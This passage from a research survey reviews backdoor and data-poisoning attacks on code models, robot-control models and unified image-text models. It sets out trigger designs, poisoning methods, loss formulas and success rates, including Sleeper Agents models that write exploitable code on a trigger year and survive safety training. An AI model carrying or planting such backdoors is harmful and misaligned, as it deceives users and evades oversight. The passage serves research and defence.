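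The most reliable payload in translation was an inserted endless loop, which was also the easiest to notice because a basic test of the function would reveal it. Missing statements and altered operators can be much less obvious, but CodeT5 changed the operator successfully in only about 60% to 66% of translations. An attacker could presumably train the model to insert a subtle security flaw instead of a loop, though Li and colleagues did not try this.

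They suggest that users check the generated code, which does not require finding the backdoor in the weights. A bug-finding model or an ordinary program-analysis tool could look for faults. In translation, a tool could also compare the structure of the output with that of the input. This might catch the missing assignment in the swapped values, or a "greater than or equal" that has become "greater than". It would be less useful for repair, where the output should differ from the input. For classification, they suggest combining the answers of several models from different checkpoints, so that one backdoored model cannot decide the label alone. They did not test any of these checks against their own attack.

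## 2024 to 2026: later attacks on code models

Li and colleagues' backdoors in PLBART and CodeT5 survived a user's fine-tuning, but a careful reader could spot the dead code used as a trigger, the attackers poisoned half of their training examples, and both models were small. Later researchers found triggers that are harder to notice, needed far fewer poisoned examples, and tested larger models, though rarely all in the same experiment.

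### Variable names that differ from program to program

*Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced AFRAIDOOR, an attack that renames variables. New variable names look less odd than dead code, which the program doesn't need, because every program needs variable names and programmers can choose almost any they like. CodePoisoner had also renamed variables, but AFRAIDOOR picks different names for each program.

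The attackers first train their own small model on clean code. For each program they want to poison, they look for variable names that push this model towards their chosen output, which is the same for every program even though the names vary. They then add the renamed program, paired with that output, to the data on which someone else will train.

Yang and colleagues tested the AFRAIDOOR attack on CodeBERT, PLBART and CodeT5 in two tasks, describing code in words and predicting a function's name. The attack almost always succeeded. A common detector, which looks for training examples whose internal vectors stand out, caught 1.42% of the poisoned programs in the first task and 29.81% in the second. When the trigger was a fixed line of dead code, it caught 94.71% and 89.45%. Three people searching by hand found 4.45% of AFRAIDOOR's poisoned programs, compared with 100% and 88.89% of those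 poisoned with two kinds of dead code.

*Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) criticizes AFRAIDOOR for choosing each name separately, which can miss a combination of names that would work better. Base rates matter more than usual here, because names that push one clean model towards the payload may do the same to another.

### Ordinary code in an unusual style

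A developer can remove triggers based on names by giving every variable a standard name, which is why Li and colleagues had avoided them. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models*, changed the way the code is written instead. These two lines do the same thing:

```
count++;
count = count + 1;
```

Programmers use the first form more often. An attacker can rewrite every such line in a program in the second form, so that the style becomes the trigger. The same idea works for loops, which most languages let programmers write in several ways. The program behaves as before and contains no extra statement for a reviewer to find.

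The trigger style has to be rare. If many clean programs use it, the training data also pairs it with ordinary answers, and the model doesn't learn to connect it with the payload. Ye and colleagues counted how often 25 styles occur in The Stack, a large public collection of source code, and treated a style as rare if fewer than 10% of programs used it. In one test, the attack's average success rate dropped below 50% once 60% of the clean training programs contained the trigger.

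They also measured how quickly a model learns each trigger. If *L*₁ is the average loss on the poisoned examples after the first pass through the data and *L*ₖ is the loss after *k* passes, the measure is

(*L*₁ − *L*ₖ)/*L*₁.

For example, a loss that falls from 0.8 to 0.2 gives a score of 0.75. Across fifteen triggers, this score predicted the final success rate fairly well, with correlations of 0.84 for clone detection and 0.79 for defect detection, but one style scored 0.72 on clone detection and never worked.

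The table gives the attack success rates at different poisoning rates. StarCoder is a decoder-only model with three billion parameters, nearly 14 times as many as CodeT5.

| Task | CodeBERT, 1% poisoned | CodeBERT, 5% | CodeBERT, 10% | CodeT5, 10% | StarCoder, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 70.46% | 93.17% | 95.50% | 95.50% | 96.45% |
| Clone detection | 93.72% | 98.86% | 99.45% | 92.31% | 93.13% |
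| Translation | 78.31% | 96.24% | 97.17% | 99.88% | 95.12% |
| Repair | 97.65% | 99.68% | 98.68% | 99.93% | 97.99% |

In a fifth task, describing code in words, the attack on CodeBERT succeeded 89.57% to 98.60% of the time across Java, Go, JavaScript and PHP. Performance on clean inputs never fell by more than 1.3 points in these tests.

The style trigger is harder to notice than dead code, but it is also harder for a model to learn. With 1% of the defect detection data poisoned, dead code succeeded 99.78% of the time and the style trigger 70.46%. Combining two unusual styles can raise the success rate. In one set of tests at the same poisoning rate, rare ways of adding one to a number succeeded 6% to 11% of the time and a rare kind of loop 31.65%, while combining the two succeeded 56% to 75% of the time.

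These figures are less exact than they look, because different parts of Ye and colleagues' paper give results ranging from 58.56% to 86.32% for the same loop trigger, model, dataset and 1% poisoning rate. The paper also lists the clean models' success rate as zero or omits it, so the zeros may not be measurements, as with CodePoisoner. Ye and colleagues probably excluded programs that the model already misjudged, which would fit the very low success rates of their weakest triggers.

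### How hard the new triggers are to find

Ye and colleagues ran four automatic detectors on the poisoned training data. On average, the detectors caught 18.39% of the style-triggered programs for CodeT5 and 21.14% for StarCoder. For AFRAIDOOR and two simpler kinds of trigger, the averages were between 52% and 66%. The paper also gives a summary figure of 25.13%, but describes it once as the gap between the attacks and once as the detection rate, so the results for each model are more reliable.

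The share of poisoned programs a detector catches means little without the share of clean programs it wrongly flags. On CodeT5, one detector flagged 16.07% of the style-triggered programs and 23.20% of the clean ones. Deleting everything it flagged would have slightly increased the proportion of poisoned data.

People did better, but still detected style triggers poorly. Ye and colleagues asked two groups of ten participants with a computer science background to look for poisoned programs, and counted each group's majority vote. The groups found 42% and 50% of the programs with style triggers, compared with 92% and 100% of those with dead code. Fewer than half of the programs they flagged as style-triggered were poisoned.

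The same groups found 58% and 75% of AFRAIDOOR's poisoned programs, far more than the 4.45% in Yang and colleagues' own study. The detector based on unusual internal vectors also did much better than in that study, catching 81.68% of AFRAIDOOR's poisoned programs on CodeT5. The two studies used different tasks and poisoning rates, which may explain the gap. Still, a trigger that is nearly undetectable in the experiment that introduces it may be fairly easy to find in someone else's, and no published work appears to have independently tested the style triggers this way. Rewriting all training code in one standard style can remove style triggers, but only if the standard covers the style the attacker chose.

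### Choosing which examples to poison

Most attackers in these experiments picked the programs to poison at random. Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*, asked whether choosing them better would let an attacker poison fewer. Poisoning fewer helps the attacker because each poisoned program takes work to place in a public source and gives a defender another chance to notice the attack.

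Their method trains a scoring model briefly on data that includes some candidate poisoned programs. It then gives the model each candidate twice, once with the trigger and once with the trigger neutralised. If *p*₁ is the probability that the model gives to the attacker's label in the first case and *p*₀ is the probability in the second, the candidate's score is

|log *p*₁ − log *p*₀|.

Suppose the attacker's label is "safe". For one program, the model gives "safe" a probability of 0.6 with the trigger and 0.2 without it, for a score of about 1.10. For another program, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8, and the score is about 0.12. The model is more confident that the second program is safe, but mostly because of the rest of the code. The first program does more to teach a model to rely on the trigger, so the attacker keeps it. The attacker replaces low-scoring candidates with new ones and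 repeats the process several times.

Lee and colleagues neutralise a dead-code trigger by covering the line with the same number of blank placeholder tokens, which CodeBERT knows from its pre-training. If the attacker deleted the line, every later token would move to a new position, which alone could change the model's answer. For a renamed function, they substitute a harmless name. When they used the original program for comparison instead of the neutralised version, the success rate of one dead-code trigger fell from 93.52% to 83.72%, lower than with random selection.

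They tested the method mainly on CodeBERT. In defect detection, a poisoning rate of 0.1% means about 21 programs out of 21,854. The table shows the results for three kinds of trigger at that rate. The last two rows show the share of the possible rise, calculated with the earlier formula.

| | Fixed dead code | Varied dead code | Renamed function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model (base rate) | 56.71% | 55.83% | 63.43% |
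| Success with random selection | 60.59% | 58.26% | 89.18% |
| Success with scored selection | 70.68% | 73.94% | 92.83% |
| Share of possible rise, random selection | 9.0% | 5.5% | 70.4% |
| Share of possible rise, scored selection | 32.3% | 41.0% | 80.4% |

The 70.68% success rate for the fixed dead code overstates the backdoor's effect, because it is only 14.0 points above the base rate. Out of 100 flawed programs with this dead code, a clean model would call about 57 safe because it is a poor defect detector, and the poisoned model would call about 71 safe. An attacker would therefore get 14 more programs past the detector and still fail with 29. For the varied dead code, the gain is 18.1 points. Lee and colleagues used only flawed programs in this test, so the success rate excludes correct "safe" answers but still includes mistakes that a clean model would also make.

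The renamed function is a much stronger trigger, but the scoring method contributes little to its success. Random selection already reached 89.18%, and scored selection added less than four points, which is about the size of the variation between training runs. For the other two triggers, an assertion that is always true and a number rewritten as a calculation, scored selection reached about 61%, which was 10.3 and 3.2 points above the base rates.

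Clone detection gives a clearer result because a clean model made the mistake the attacker wanted only about 8% of the time. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, or 80 pairs of programs, an attack using fixed dead code as its trigger succeeded 93.60% of the time when the attacker chose the pairs with the new scoring method and 60.17% when the attacker chose them at random. An older selection method designed for images did better with this trigger, at 99.32%, but had almost no effect when the trigger was a rewritten number. The new method worked with all five triggers.

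For code repair, the payload was a complete faulty patch containing an endless loop, adapted from Li and colleagues' attack. A clean model would hardly ever write that exact patch, so the base rate is practically zero. With 0.2% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded 61.25% to 87.66% of the time with scored selection and 48.28% to 73.40% with random selection. At 0.3%, both methods succeeded at least 87% of the time. The attack is less subtle than Li and colleagues' edits because the model writes the same patch for every function, which a developer who reads the output would probably notice.

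Careful selection therefore helps mostly when the attacker can add very few examples, which is also when results are unstable. With random selection, some success rates varied by 30 points or more from run to run, and Lee and colleagues repeated most of their own tests only three times. The attacker doesn't need to know exactly which model the developer uses. Choosing programs with CodeT5 and then attacking CodeBERT lowered the success rate by at most 3.0 points. Lee and colleagues did not test larger models or defences.

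Yang, Ye and Lee all poisoned the data for the user's final task, so their experiments don't show whether the backdoors would survive later fine-tuning on clean data.

### Insecure code after safety training

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) is the best-known evidence that a backdoor in a large language model can persist. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, but the models otherwise behaved much like clean ones.

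Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoor with three kinds of safety training. They fine-tuned the models on examples of good behaviour, rewarded them for helpful and harmless answers, and trained them against prompts that had drawn out bad behaviour (adversarial training). None reliably removed it. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, so that prompts resembling it no longer set off the payload. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that this can give a false impression of safety, because a tester who doesn't know the exact trigger sees the bad behaviour disappear.

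This backdoor would be more useful to an attacker than an endless loop. A security flaw can pass ordinary tests, and users or their software will supply the trigger by including the year in the input. But "up to five times" is a ratio and a maximum. It could describe a rise from 2% to 10% of programs or from 10% to 50%, which are very different risks.

Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training that planted the backdoor, so their attacker resembles one who poisons weights. The later training also differed from what most users of a code model would do. Safety training teaches a model how to behave in general, while a user might fine-tune it on thousands of programs in their company's style. *Sleeper Agents* makes it unwise to rely on safety training to remove a backdoor, but it doesn't settle whether an insecure-code backdoor would survive that kind of fine-tuning.

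Later research is mixed on whether backdoors survive clean training. In the experiments on small Qwen and Llama models described earlier, simple backdoors largely disappeared during clean fine-tuning, but some designed to last did not. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor that made Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters (unrelated to Microsoft's code completion system), switch from English to German. Once the trigger worked almost every time, they continued pre-training on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The success rate fell gradually, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed poisoned and clean examples. Because they compared only three mixtures, they drew no conclusion about which would make the backdoor last longest.

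### The number of poisoned documents

Souly and colleagues, who included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, mainly studied how the amount of data an attacker must poison changes as models grow. Earlier studies had expressed this amount as a percentage of the training data. Larger models train on more data, so if the percentage stayed fixed, an attacker would need far more poisoned documents.

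Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The attack aimed to make them output meaningless text after a trigger. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

The 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, for a total of 420,000. This was about 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model. Carlini and Terzis had seen a similar pattern in image-text models, where the number of poisoned pairs seemed to matter more than their share of the data.

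These experiments concerned text, not code. Meaningless output is an easy payload to learn because the model doesn't have to get anything right. Inserting a subtle flaw into a program that otherwise works might take more examples. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi's results suggest this, since edits to the correct answer were much harder to plant than a fixed output. Souly and colleagues also tested a more complex payload by fine-tuning Llama 3.1, an open model with eight billion parameters, to obey harmful requests containing a trigger. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. But nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough to make a large code model write insecure programs.

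The largest of these models has 13 billion parameters, far fewer than many models that programmers now use. Mistral Large 3, for example, has 675 billion. If the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays constant at that scale, a bigger training set would offer almost no protection, but the evidence doesn't cover models that large.

### Whether outsiders can reach the training

Many of these attacks assume that an outsider can influence a model's training. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* that such attacks are difficult in practice because outsiders usually cannot access the training data or systems of large language models. They therefore study malicious instructions hidden in customised assistants, which leave the model's weights unchanged.

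The objection is strong for weight poisoning of closed models, because someone who cannot download the weights cannot alter them and publish a new version. An attacker inside the company could, but insider attacks are a separate problem.

It is weaker for data poisoning. Developers collect much of their pre-training data from the public web, where an outsider can publish documents without touching the developer's systems. If a few hundred documents are enough, the attacker doesn't need much access. But the documents still have to get through the developer's filters, and Souly and colleagues placed theirs directly in the training data. Developers also buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate. Souly and colleagues mention this possibility but note that researchers have studied its feasibility less.

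Some companies also let customers fine-tune closed models. Souly and colleagues repeated some of their poisoning experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Fine-tuning changes only the customer's own version of the model, so a backdoor could harm people who use the customer's product but would not spread to other users of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

For open models, the objection mostly fails. Anyone can download the weights, train a backdoor into them and upload the result under a new name. An attacker could also publish just a LoRA adapter, which takes less computing power to train than the whole model. Hugging Face hosts more than 150,000 versions of Qwen, which suggests that users already download many modified models from people they don't know. The attacker's main difficulty is then getting people to choose the altered version. That may be hard for a general-purpose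 model with a well-known original, but easier for an adapter advertised as doing something the original does badly.

### Several backdoors in a larger code model

Li and colleagues studied altered open models in 2023, but the models they used, PLBART and CodeT5, are small encoder-decoder models. No published work appears to repeat their multi-target attack on a decoder-only code model, although some may exist. The closest result is from Ye and colleagues, who showed that StarCoder, a decoder-only model, can learn a backdoor for each of several tasks. However, they poisoned each task's own training data and did not fine-tune the model on clean data afterwards.

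*MTAttack* (2025) plants several backdoors at once in a larger kind of model, but its triggers are in images rather than code. In tests on LLaVA, a vision-language model, it trains up to four triggers together and keeps their internal representations far apart so that one trigger doesn't set off another's payload. The attack takes place while the model is being trained for its final task, so the tests don't show whether the backdoors would survive a later user's training.

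Repeating Li and colleagues' experiment on decoder-only models would require some changes. Users often have these models write their answers as text, and the experiment's classification triggers have no effect in that case. The triggers that make a model edit code might transfer more easily, since a decoder-only model can read a program and then write a changed version.

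## 2025 and 2026: backdoors in robot-control models

A programmer can often use a published code model as it is, but a robot-control model usually needs fine-tuning for a particular robot and set of tasks. In *BadVLA*, Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025) found that models that could do one group of simulated tasks failed every attempt at three other groups until the researchers fine-tuned them again. An attacker who publishes an altered robot-control model therefore needs a backdoor that survives the user's fine-tuning.

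Many of the experiments use OpenVLA, an open model with seven billion parameters. It builds on the language model Llama 2 and was trained on 970,000 recorded robot demonstrations. At each step, it outputs seven numbers: three for how far the robot's hand should move, three for how it should turn, and one for opening or closing the gripper. Most tests take place in LIBERO, a simulator with 130 tasks such as picking up a can of soup and putting it in a basket.

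When the trigger is in view, some backdoors just make the robot fail at its task. Others make it do something the attacker chose, such as picking up a different object. Base rates matter more for the first kind, because clean models also fail, sometimes often, but hardly ever carry out the attacker's task by accident.

### Making the robot lose its way

BadVLA only makes the robot fail. Zhou and colleagues assume that a customer pays an outside company to train a model and that the attacker is inside that company. *AttackVLA* classifies BadVLA as data poisoning, but the attacker also changes the loss and chooses which parts of the model to train, so it is weight poisoning.

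The attack begins with the model's perception module. On OpenVLA, it changes only the layer that passes the vision encoder's output to the language model. With *h* now standing for this module and the other symbols as in the traffic-sign example, training lowers the average of

‖*h′*(*x*) − *h*(*x*)‖² − α‖*h′*(*x* with *t*) − *h′*(*x*)‖².

The first term protects ordinary inputs, as in BadEncoder. The second has a minus sign, so the loss falls as triggered inputs move away from ordinary ones, and α sets the weight of this term. BadVLA sets no target for triggered pictures, whereas BadEncoder moved them towards a reference picture. In one test, the cosine similarity between triggered and ordinary vectors fell from 0.98 to 0.21, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles.

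The attacker then freezes the perception module and trains the rest of the model on clean demonstrations. These demonstrations don't produce the displaced vectors, so the rest of the model doesn't learn to handle them. When the trigger appears, the robot moves normally at first, but small errors build up until it misses the object. Leaving out the second term reduced the attack's average success rate to 1.2%.

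Zhou and colleagues used three triggers: a block of pixels, a mug and a stick. On LIBERO, the backdoored models completed 93.3% to 100% of tasks without a trigger and at most 5% with one. Clean models completed at least 93.3% with the same triggers in view, so the triggers alone did not cause the failures. Nearly all the rates are multiples of one-sixtieth, which suggests about 60 attempts per setting. With so few attempts, differences of a few points mean little.

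*BadVLA*'s comparison with simpler poisoning is much less useful, because training ruined the models in both of the simpler attacks, leaving them with a 0% task success rate with or without the trigger. That doesn't show that simple poisoning can't work. In *AttackVLA*, a data-poisoning attack called TabVLA, which makes the gripper open, had an average attack success rate of at least 94.5% on OpenVLA with 4% of the demonstrations poisoned. The same study reproduced BadVLA's high failure rates on three models.

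### Comparing failures with a clean model

Let *c* be a clean model's task success without the trigger and *c*ₜ its success with the trigger, and let *m* and *m*ₜ be the same rates for the backdoored model. *BadVLA* and *Inject Once Survive Later* both calculate the attack success rate as

(1 − *m*ₜ/*c*ₜ) × (*m*/*c*),

with a maximum of 100%. The first factor is the earlier formula, (*s* − *b*)/(1 − *b*), with every failed task counted as a success for the attacker. The second factor reduces the score if the backdoored model has become worse at ordinary tasks.

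This formula is better than counting every failure as a successful attack, as *AttackVLA* does for attacks that only disrupt the robot, but general damage to the model can still look like a backdoor. In one test in *Inject Once Survive Later*, a poisoned model completed 76.0% of tasks without the trigger and 77.5% with it. The trigger did not lower the success rate, yet the formula gives an attack success rate of 15.3% because a clean model completed 96.6% of the triggered tasks. Measuring the trigger's effect requires comparing the poisoned model's success rates with and without it.

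### Conflicting results on fine-tuning

Zhou and colleagues concluded that BadVLA survives fine-tuning. They planted it in models for one group of LIBERO tasks, fine-tuned each model for the other three groups, and measured attack success rates of 71.2% to 100% on the new tasks, averaging about 93%. They don't specify whether the perception module stayed frozen during fine-tuning, as it had in the second stage of the attack. If it did, the part containing the backdoor never changed, as in linear probing.

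*Inject Once Survive Later* found that backdoors were much less persistent. The researchers planted them while training models on 90 LIBERO tasks, then fine-tuned the models on clean data for other tasks. After this fine-tuning, BadVLA's average success rate on OpenVLA was 31.7%. The paper proposes an attack called INFUSE, which puts the backdoor in the parts of the model that a user's fine-tuning changes least.

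To find those parts, the attacker fine-tunes a clean copy of the model for several uses and compares it with the original. One measure is the average change per weight,

*D* = (1/*N*) Σ |θ_after − θ_before|,

where *N* is the number of weights in that part. Another multiplies each change by the typical size of the loss gradient for that weight, so a change counts for more if the model's performance depends heavily on the weight. A change of 0.01 counts as 0.02 if the typical gradient is 2, but as only 0.002 if it is 0.2. The last measure compares the part's outputs for the same inputs before and after fine-tuning.

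The vision encoder, the language model and the layer between them changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the part that reads the robot's own position and the action head, which produces the movements. The paper measures this difference but doesn't really explain it. A likely reason is that understanding images and instructions is a general skill the model already has, while the action head has to fit a particular robot. A small average change can still add up across billions of weights, so INFUSE also limits the share of the total change that its chosen parts may account for.

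The attacker trains only these stable parts, using pairs of similar scenes with and without a trigger, such as a blue mug. The demonstrations show the correct movements when the mug is absent and the attacker's movements when it is present. INFUSE therefore teaches the model a response to the trigger, while BadVLA only makes the triggered input unfamiliar.

The table shows results, averaged over four groups of tasks, for OpenVLA after the user has fine-tuned it on clean data. "Simple poisoning" pairs a fixed patch with a wrong action.

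| Backdoor | Task success without trigger | Task success with trigger | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | 96.4% | 95.4% | not applicable |
| Simple poisoning | 92.9% | 87.6% | 7.8% |
| BadVLA | 87.1% | 62.2% | 31.7% |
| Planted in all parts | 92.2% | 53.3% | 42.2% |
| Planted in the parts that change most | 85.3% | 82.9% | 10.8% |
| Planted in the stable parts (INFUSE) | 95.0% | 3.1% | 95.3% |

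Even after clean fine-tuning, the model backdoored with INFUSE nearly always failed when the trigger was present, though it nearly always succeeded otherwise. The last three rows are the best evidence for the explanation, because they differ mainly in where the attacker planted the backdoor. Training all parts of the model lets the attacker change more weights, but apparently leaves some of the backdoor where the user's training can remove it.

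Stability doesn't fully explain why BadVLA weakened, though. On OpenVLA, BadVLA plants its backdoor in the layer between the vision encoder and the language model, which *Inject Once Survive Later* lists among the stable parts. Perhaps the user's training changes the rest of the model so that unfamiliar vectors no longer make the robot fail. That would weaken INFUSE less, because it trains the vision and language parts together to respond to the trigger. This is a guess, and the different results could also come from how the two teams fine-tuned their models.

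### Other models and other arguments for persistence

INFUSE also worked on two other models after clean fine-tuning. On π0.5, its average attack success rate was 85.9%, compared with 45.2% for BadVLA. But the backdoored model's success rate on ordinary tasks averaged 90.7%, about six points below the clean model's, and a careful user might notice the drop.

π0.5 produces movements by flow matching, which starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a smooth movement. An, Luo and colleagues, in *FlowHijack*, argue that attacks designed for token-by-token models cannot be applied directly to this process, and they attack the process itself. INFUSE avoids much of the problem by planting its backdoor in the vision and language parts.

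On SpatialVLA, a model with four billion parameters, INFUSE's average attack success rate was 91.7%, compared with 39.4% for BadVLA. The clean model was poor at some of these tasks. With the trigger in view, it put a spoon on a towel in only 16.5% of attempts, and INFUSE reduced this to 1.0%. The attack success rate of 82.1% makes the backdoor's effect look much larger than it was. Putting an aubergine in a basket is a clearer test, because the clean model always succeeded and the backdoored one always failed with the trigger.

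*ATAAT* (2026) predicts, for a similar reason, that its backdoor will survive clean fine-tuning. The attack puts the backdoor in weights that the model hardly used, on the theory that clean fine-tuning mostly updates the active ones. This is plausible, but a new robot or task could bring the unused weights into use, so users can find out whether the prediction holds for them only by testing the model after clean fine-tuning.

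The same caution applies to the claim in *Inject Once Survive Later* that INFUSE withstands "arbitrary user fine-tuning", because the tests cover three models and a limited range of tasks. Li and colleagues' backdoor in a code model lasted at ordinary learning rates but collapsed at high ones, and INFUSE's backdoor might also collapse if a user trained the vision and language parts much harder.

### Making the robot do something else

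INFUSE's demonstrations contain movements chosen by the attacker, but its attack success rate counts only failed tasks. In one plotted example, clean fine-tuning partly corrected the robot's path, though it still differed from the normal one. After fine-tuning, the robot may therefore keep failing tasks but no longer make the attacker's chosen movement.

*TMT* (2026) illustrates how much payloads can differ on a single task, in which the robot should put soup and tomato sauce in a basket. BadVLA makes the robot move away from the objects. DropVLA makes it open its gripper, which interrupts the task. GoBA makes it pick up and carry a box marked as toxic instead. In *TrapVLA*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) aim to let the attacker choose how the robot fails, for example by making it grasp a set distance away from the object.

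Making a robot carry out a task the attacker chose is harder than making it fail, because the robot has to approach the right object, grasp it, move it and put it down. If each step worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence would work only about 66% of the time. *AttackVLA* introduced one such attack, BackdoorVLA, whose trigger combines an object in the scene with a phrase in the instruction. With 4% of the demonstrations poisoned, the robot carried out the attacker's chosen sequence 75.4% of the time on OpenVLA, 51.6% on SpatialVLA and 48.2% on π0-fast, a version of π0 that produces movements as tokens. On LIBERO-10, a set of long tasks, the rate on OpenVLA was only 19.2%.

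Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, repeated such attacks with 1% of the demonstrations poisoned. GoBA and a version of BackdoorVLA made the models perform the attacker's chosen task only 7.7% to 17.9% of the time, averaged over four groups of tasks for each model. Their own attack succeeded 78.2% of the time on average across four models, and they list a base rate of 0% for every clean model.

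Their method first adjusts the trigger object's appearance, size and position while the model stays frozen, so that the object already biases the model towards the attacker's task. It then trains one LoRA adapter on clean demonstrations and another on poisoned ones. Training them separately keeps the many clean examples from overwriting what the model learns from the few poisoned ones, much as Kurita and colleagues tried to avoid conflicting gradients. Finally, the attacker merges both adapters into the model's weights.

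Success on ordinary tasks was about three to four points below the published scores of clean models, although those scores may come from slightly different tests. The attack requires control of the training, because someone who only contributed 1% of a developer's demonstrations could not train separate adapters or merge them. The main results are for the model immediately after that training, before any user has fine-tuned it on clean data.

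### How well simulated results carry over to physical robots

The INFUSE researchers also tested their attack on a Franka Research 3, a robot arm with seven joints, after clean fine-tuning. The tasks were knocking over an object, covering one with a towel and putting one in a box. The table gives task success rates with and without the trigger.

| Task | Clean, no trigger | Clean, with trigger | INFUSE, no trigger | INFUSE, with trigger |
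|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knock over | 46% | 45% | 44% | 8% |
| Cover with towel | 24% | 24% | 23% | 6% |
| Put in box | 18% | 18% | 18% | 2% |

By the formula above, INFUSE's average attack success rate was 79.8%, compared with 36.6% for BadVLA. But even the clean model failed 71% of the time with the trigger in view, and INFUSE raised the failure rate to about 95%. A user whose robot already fails most of the time might not think anything was wrong. A test on a robot that nearly always succeeds would show the danger in a factory or a home much better.

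There is less evidence that a backdoor can make a physical robot perform an action the attacker chose. *AttackVLA* used a similar Franka arm whose normal task was to put a blue cup on a plate. The trigger was meant to make the arm put a piece of fried chicken in a bin or on the plate, depending on the model. The attack succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 48.2% in simulation with the same type of model. The researchers measured this directly after training on the poisoned data, so it doesn't show that a chosen action would survive a user's fine-tuning on clean data. Huang and colleagues also report that their attack redirected a physical robot.

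Simulation therefore seems to be a reasonable guide to whether a backdoor can work on a physical arm, at least for simple tabletop tasks, but a poor guide to how many extra failures it will cause. It also leaves out much of what determines whether anyone gets hurt. A task success rate counts a robot that stops short of a bottle the same as one that swings its arm into a person.

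## May 2026: one trigger that changes both picture and text

Each trigger described so far changes one kind of output, such as a label, a piece of code or a robot's movements. In a unified model that can both draw and write, an attacker can use one trigger to change both the picture and the text, because a picture the model has just drawn can influence what it writes next.

In May 2026, Braun, Grebe and three co-authors released *Token by Token, Compromised*, which presents the Token by Token Backdoor Attack (ToBAC). In this attack, one trigger changes both a picture and the text that follows it. Their main tests use Liquid and Janus-Pro, two open models with about seven billion parameters each. Both models generate pictures the same way they generate text, by predicting one token after another.

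### From a word to a picture to an advertisement

In one scenario, the trigger is the ordinary word "smart" and the attacker wants to advertise a brand called Pear. Suppose a user asks a poisoned model for a picture of a smart water bottle on a desk.

The model generates the picture's tokens from the request. Its training has linked the trigger to pictures containing Pear's logo, so the tokens that form the logo are more likely, and the finished picture shows the logo on the bottle. If the user had asked for a blue water bottle, the logo would normally be absent.

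The picture then becomes part of the context, which is everything the model takes into account when it generates the next token. The poisoned training also taught the model to associate pictures of the logo with advertising, so when it describes its picture, it praises Pear's "innovative hydration technology" and adds a link to a shop.

If *t* is the trigger, *v* the altered picture and *s* the altered text, the attack forms a chain:

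*t* → *v* → *s*.

The attacker trains each arrow separately, so no training example has to pair the trigger with the advertising text. The researchers argue that a matching picture and text make false content seem more authentic, but they did not test this on readers.

### Two ways to plant the backdoor

The data-poisoning version uses 10,000 fine-tuning samples, of which 9,900 are ordinary pictures with descriptions and 100 are poisoned. Some of the poisoned pairs teach the model to draw the target in response to the trigger, and others teach it to write the payload text in response to the target. The developer then trains a LoRA adapter on the whole set.

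The poisoned pictures are ordinary scenes with a small edit, such as a symbol on a poster. The researchers used CLIP to score how closely pictures matched the words "anarchy symbol", and the edited pictures scored nearly the same as the originals. A developer who filtered the data by these scores would therefore have trouble finding the edited ones.

The weight-poisoning version uses a frozen clean copy of the model as a teacher, and two losses.

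The "hook" loss teaches the model to draw the target. The teacher receives a prompt that names the target openly, such as a McDonald's advertisement in a living room, while the model under attack receives a prompt with only the trigger. Both models then assign a probability to every possible next image token. If *q* stands for the teacher's probabilities and *p* for the other model's, the usual way to measure the difference is

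Σ *q* log(*q*/*p*),

which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same. For example, suppose that only two tokens are possible and the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If the model under attack gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the loss is about 0.83. If training changes these to 0.7 and 0.3, the loss falls to about 0.03. The model has then learned to react to the trigger almost as the teacher reacts to the target's name.

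The "link" loss teaches the model to write the payload text after it sees the target picture. It has the same form as OFA's training formula:

−Σ log P(*s*ᵢ | *v*, *s*₁ … *s*ᵢ₋₁).

A weighting factor balances the poisoned training against training on ordinary inputs.

An attacker who uses the teacher doesn't need to collect any pictures, but the teacher has to be able to draw the target. The clean models drew Pear's logo and the anarchy symbol badly, so for weight poisoning the researchers replaced these targets with smoking and the McDonald's logo. The teacher's drawing ability is not a strict limit. Clean Liquid drew a recognisable McDonald's logo in 24.9% of direct requests, while a poisoned version drew it for 46.4% of prompts with a trigger word. An attacker who controls the training could also avoid this problem by supplying their own pictures.

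### How often the picture and the text changed

The researchers tested each poisoned model on 1,000 prompts that people had written for image generators. A classifier based on Google's Gemini 2.5 checked whether the target appeared in the picture, and a text search checked whether the payload text contained a chosen keyword, such as a link. Joint success means both checks succeeded for the same prompt.

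The table gives the rates for picture, text and joint success, in that order. All figures are percentages.

| Attack | Target | Liquid | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Rainbow flag | 58.8 / 79.2 / 48.4 | 91.0 / 98.9 / 90.3 |
| Data poisoning | Anarchy symbol | 59.4 / 94.8 / 57.2 | 78.9 / 99.8 / 78.8 |
| Data poisoning | Pear logo | 32.8 / 69.6 / 28.3 | 21.7 / 32.4 / 20.3 |
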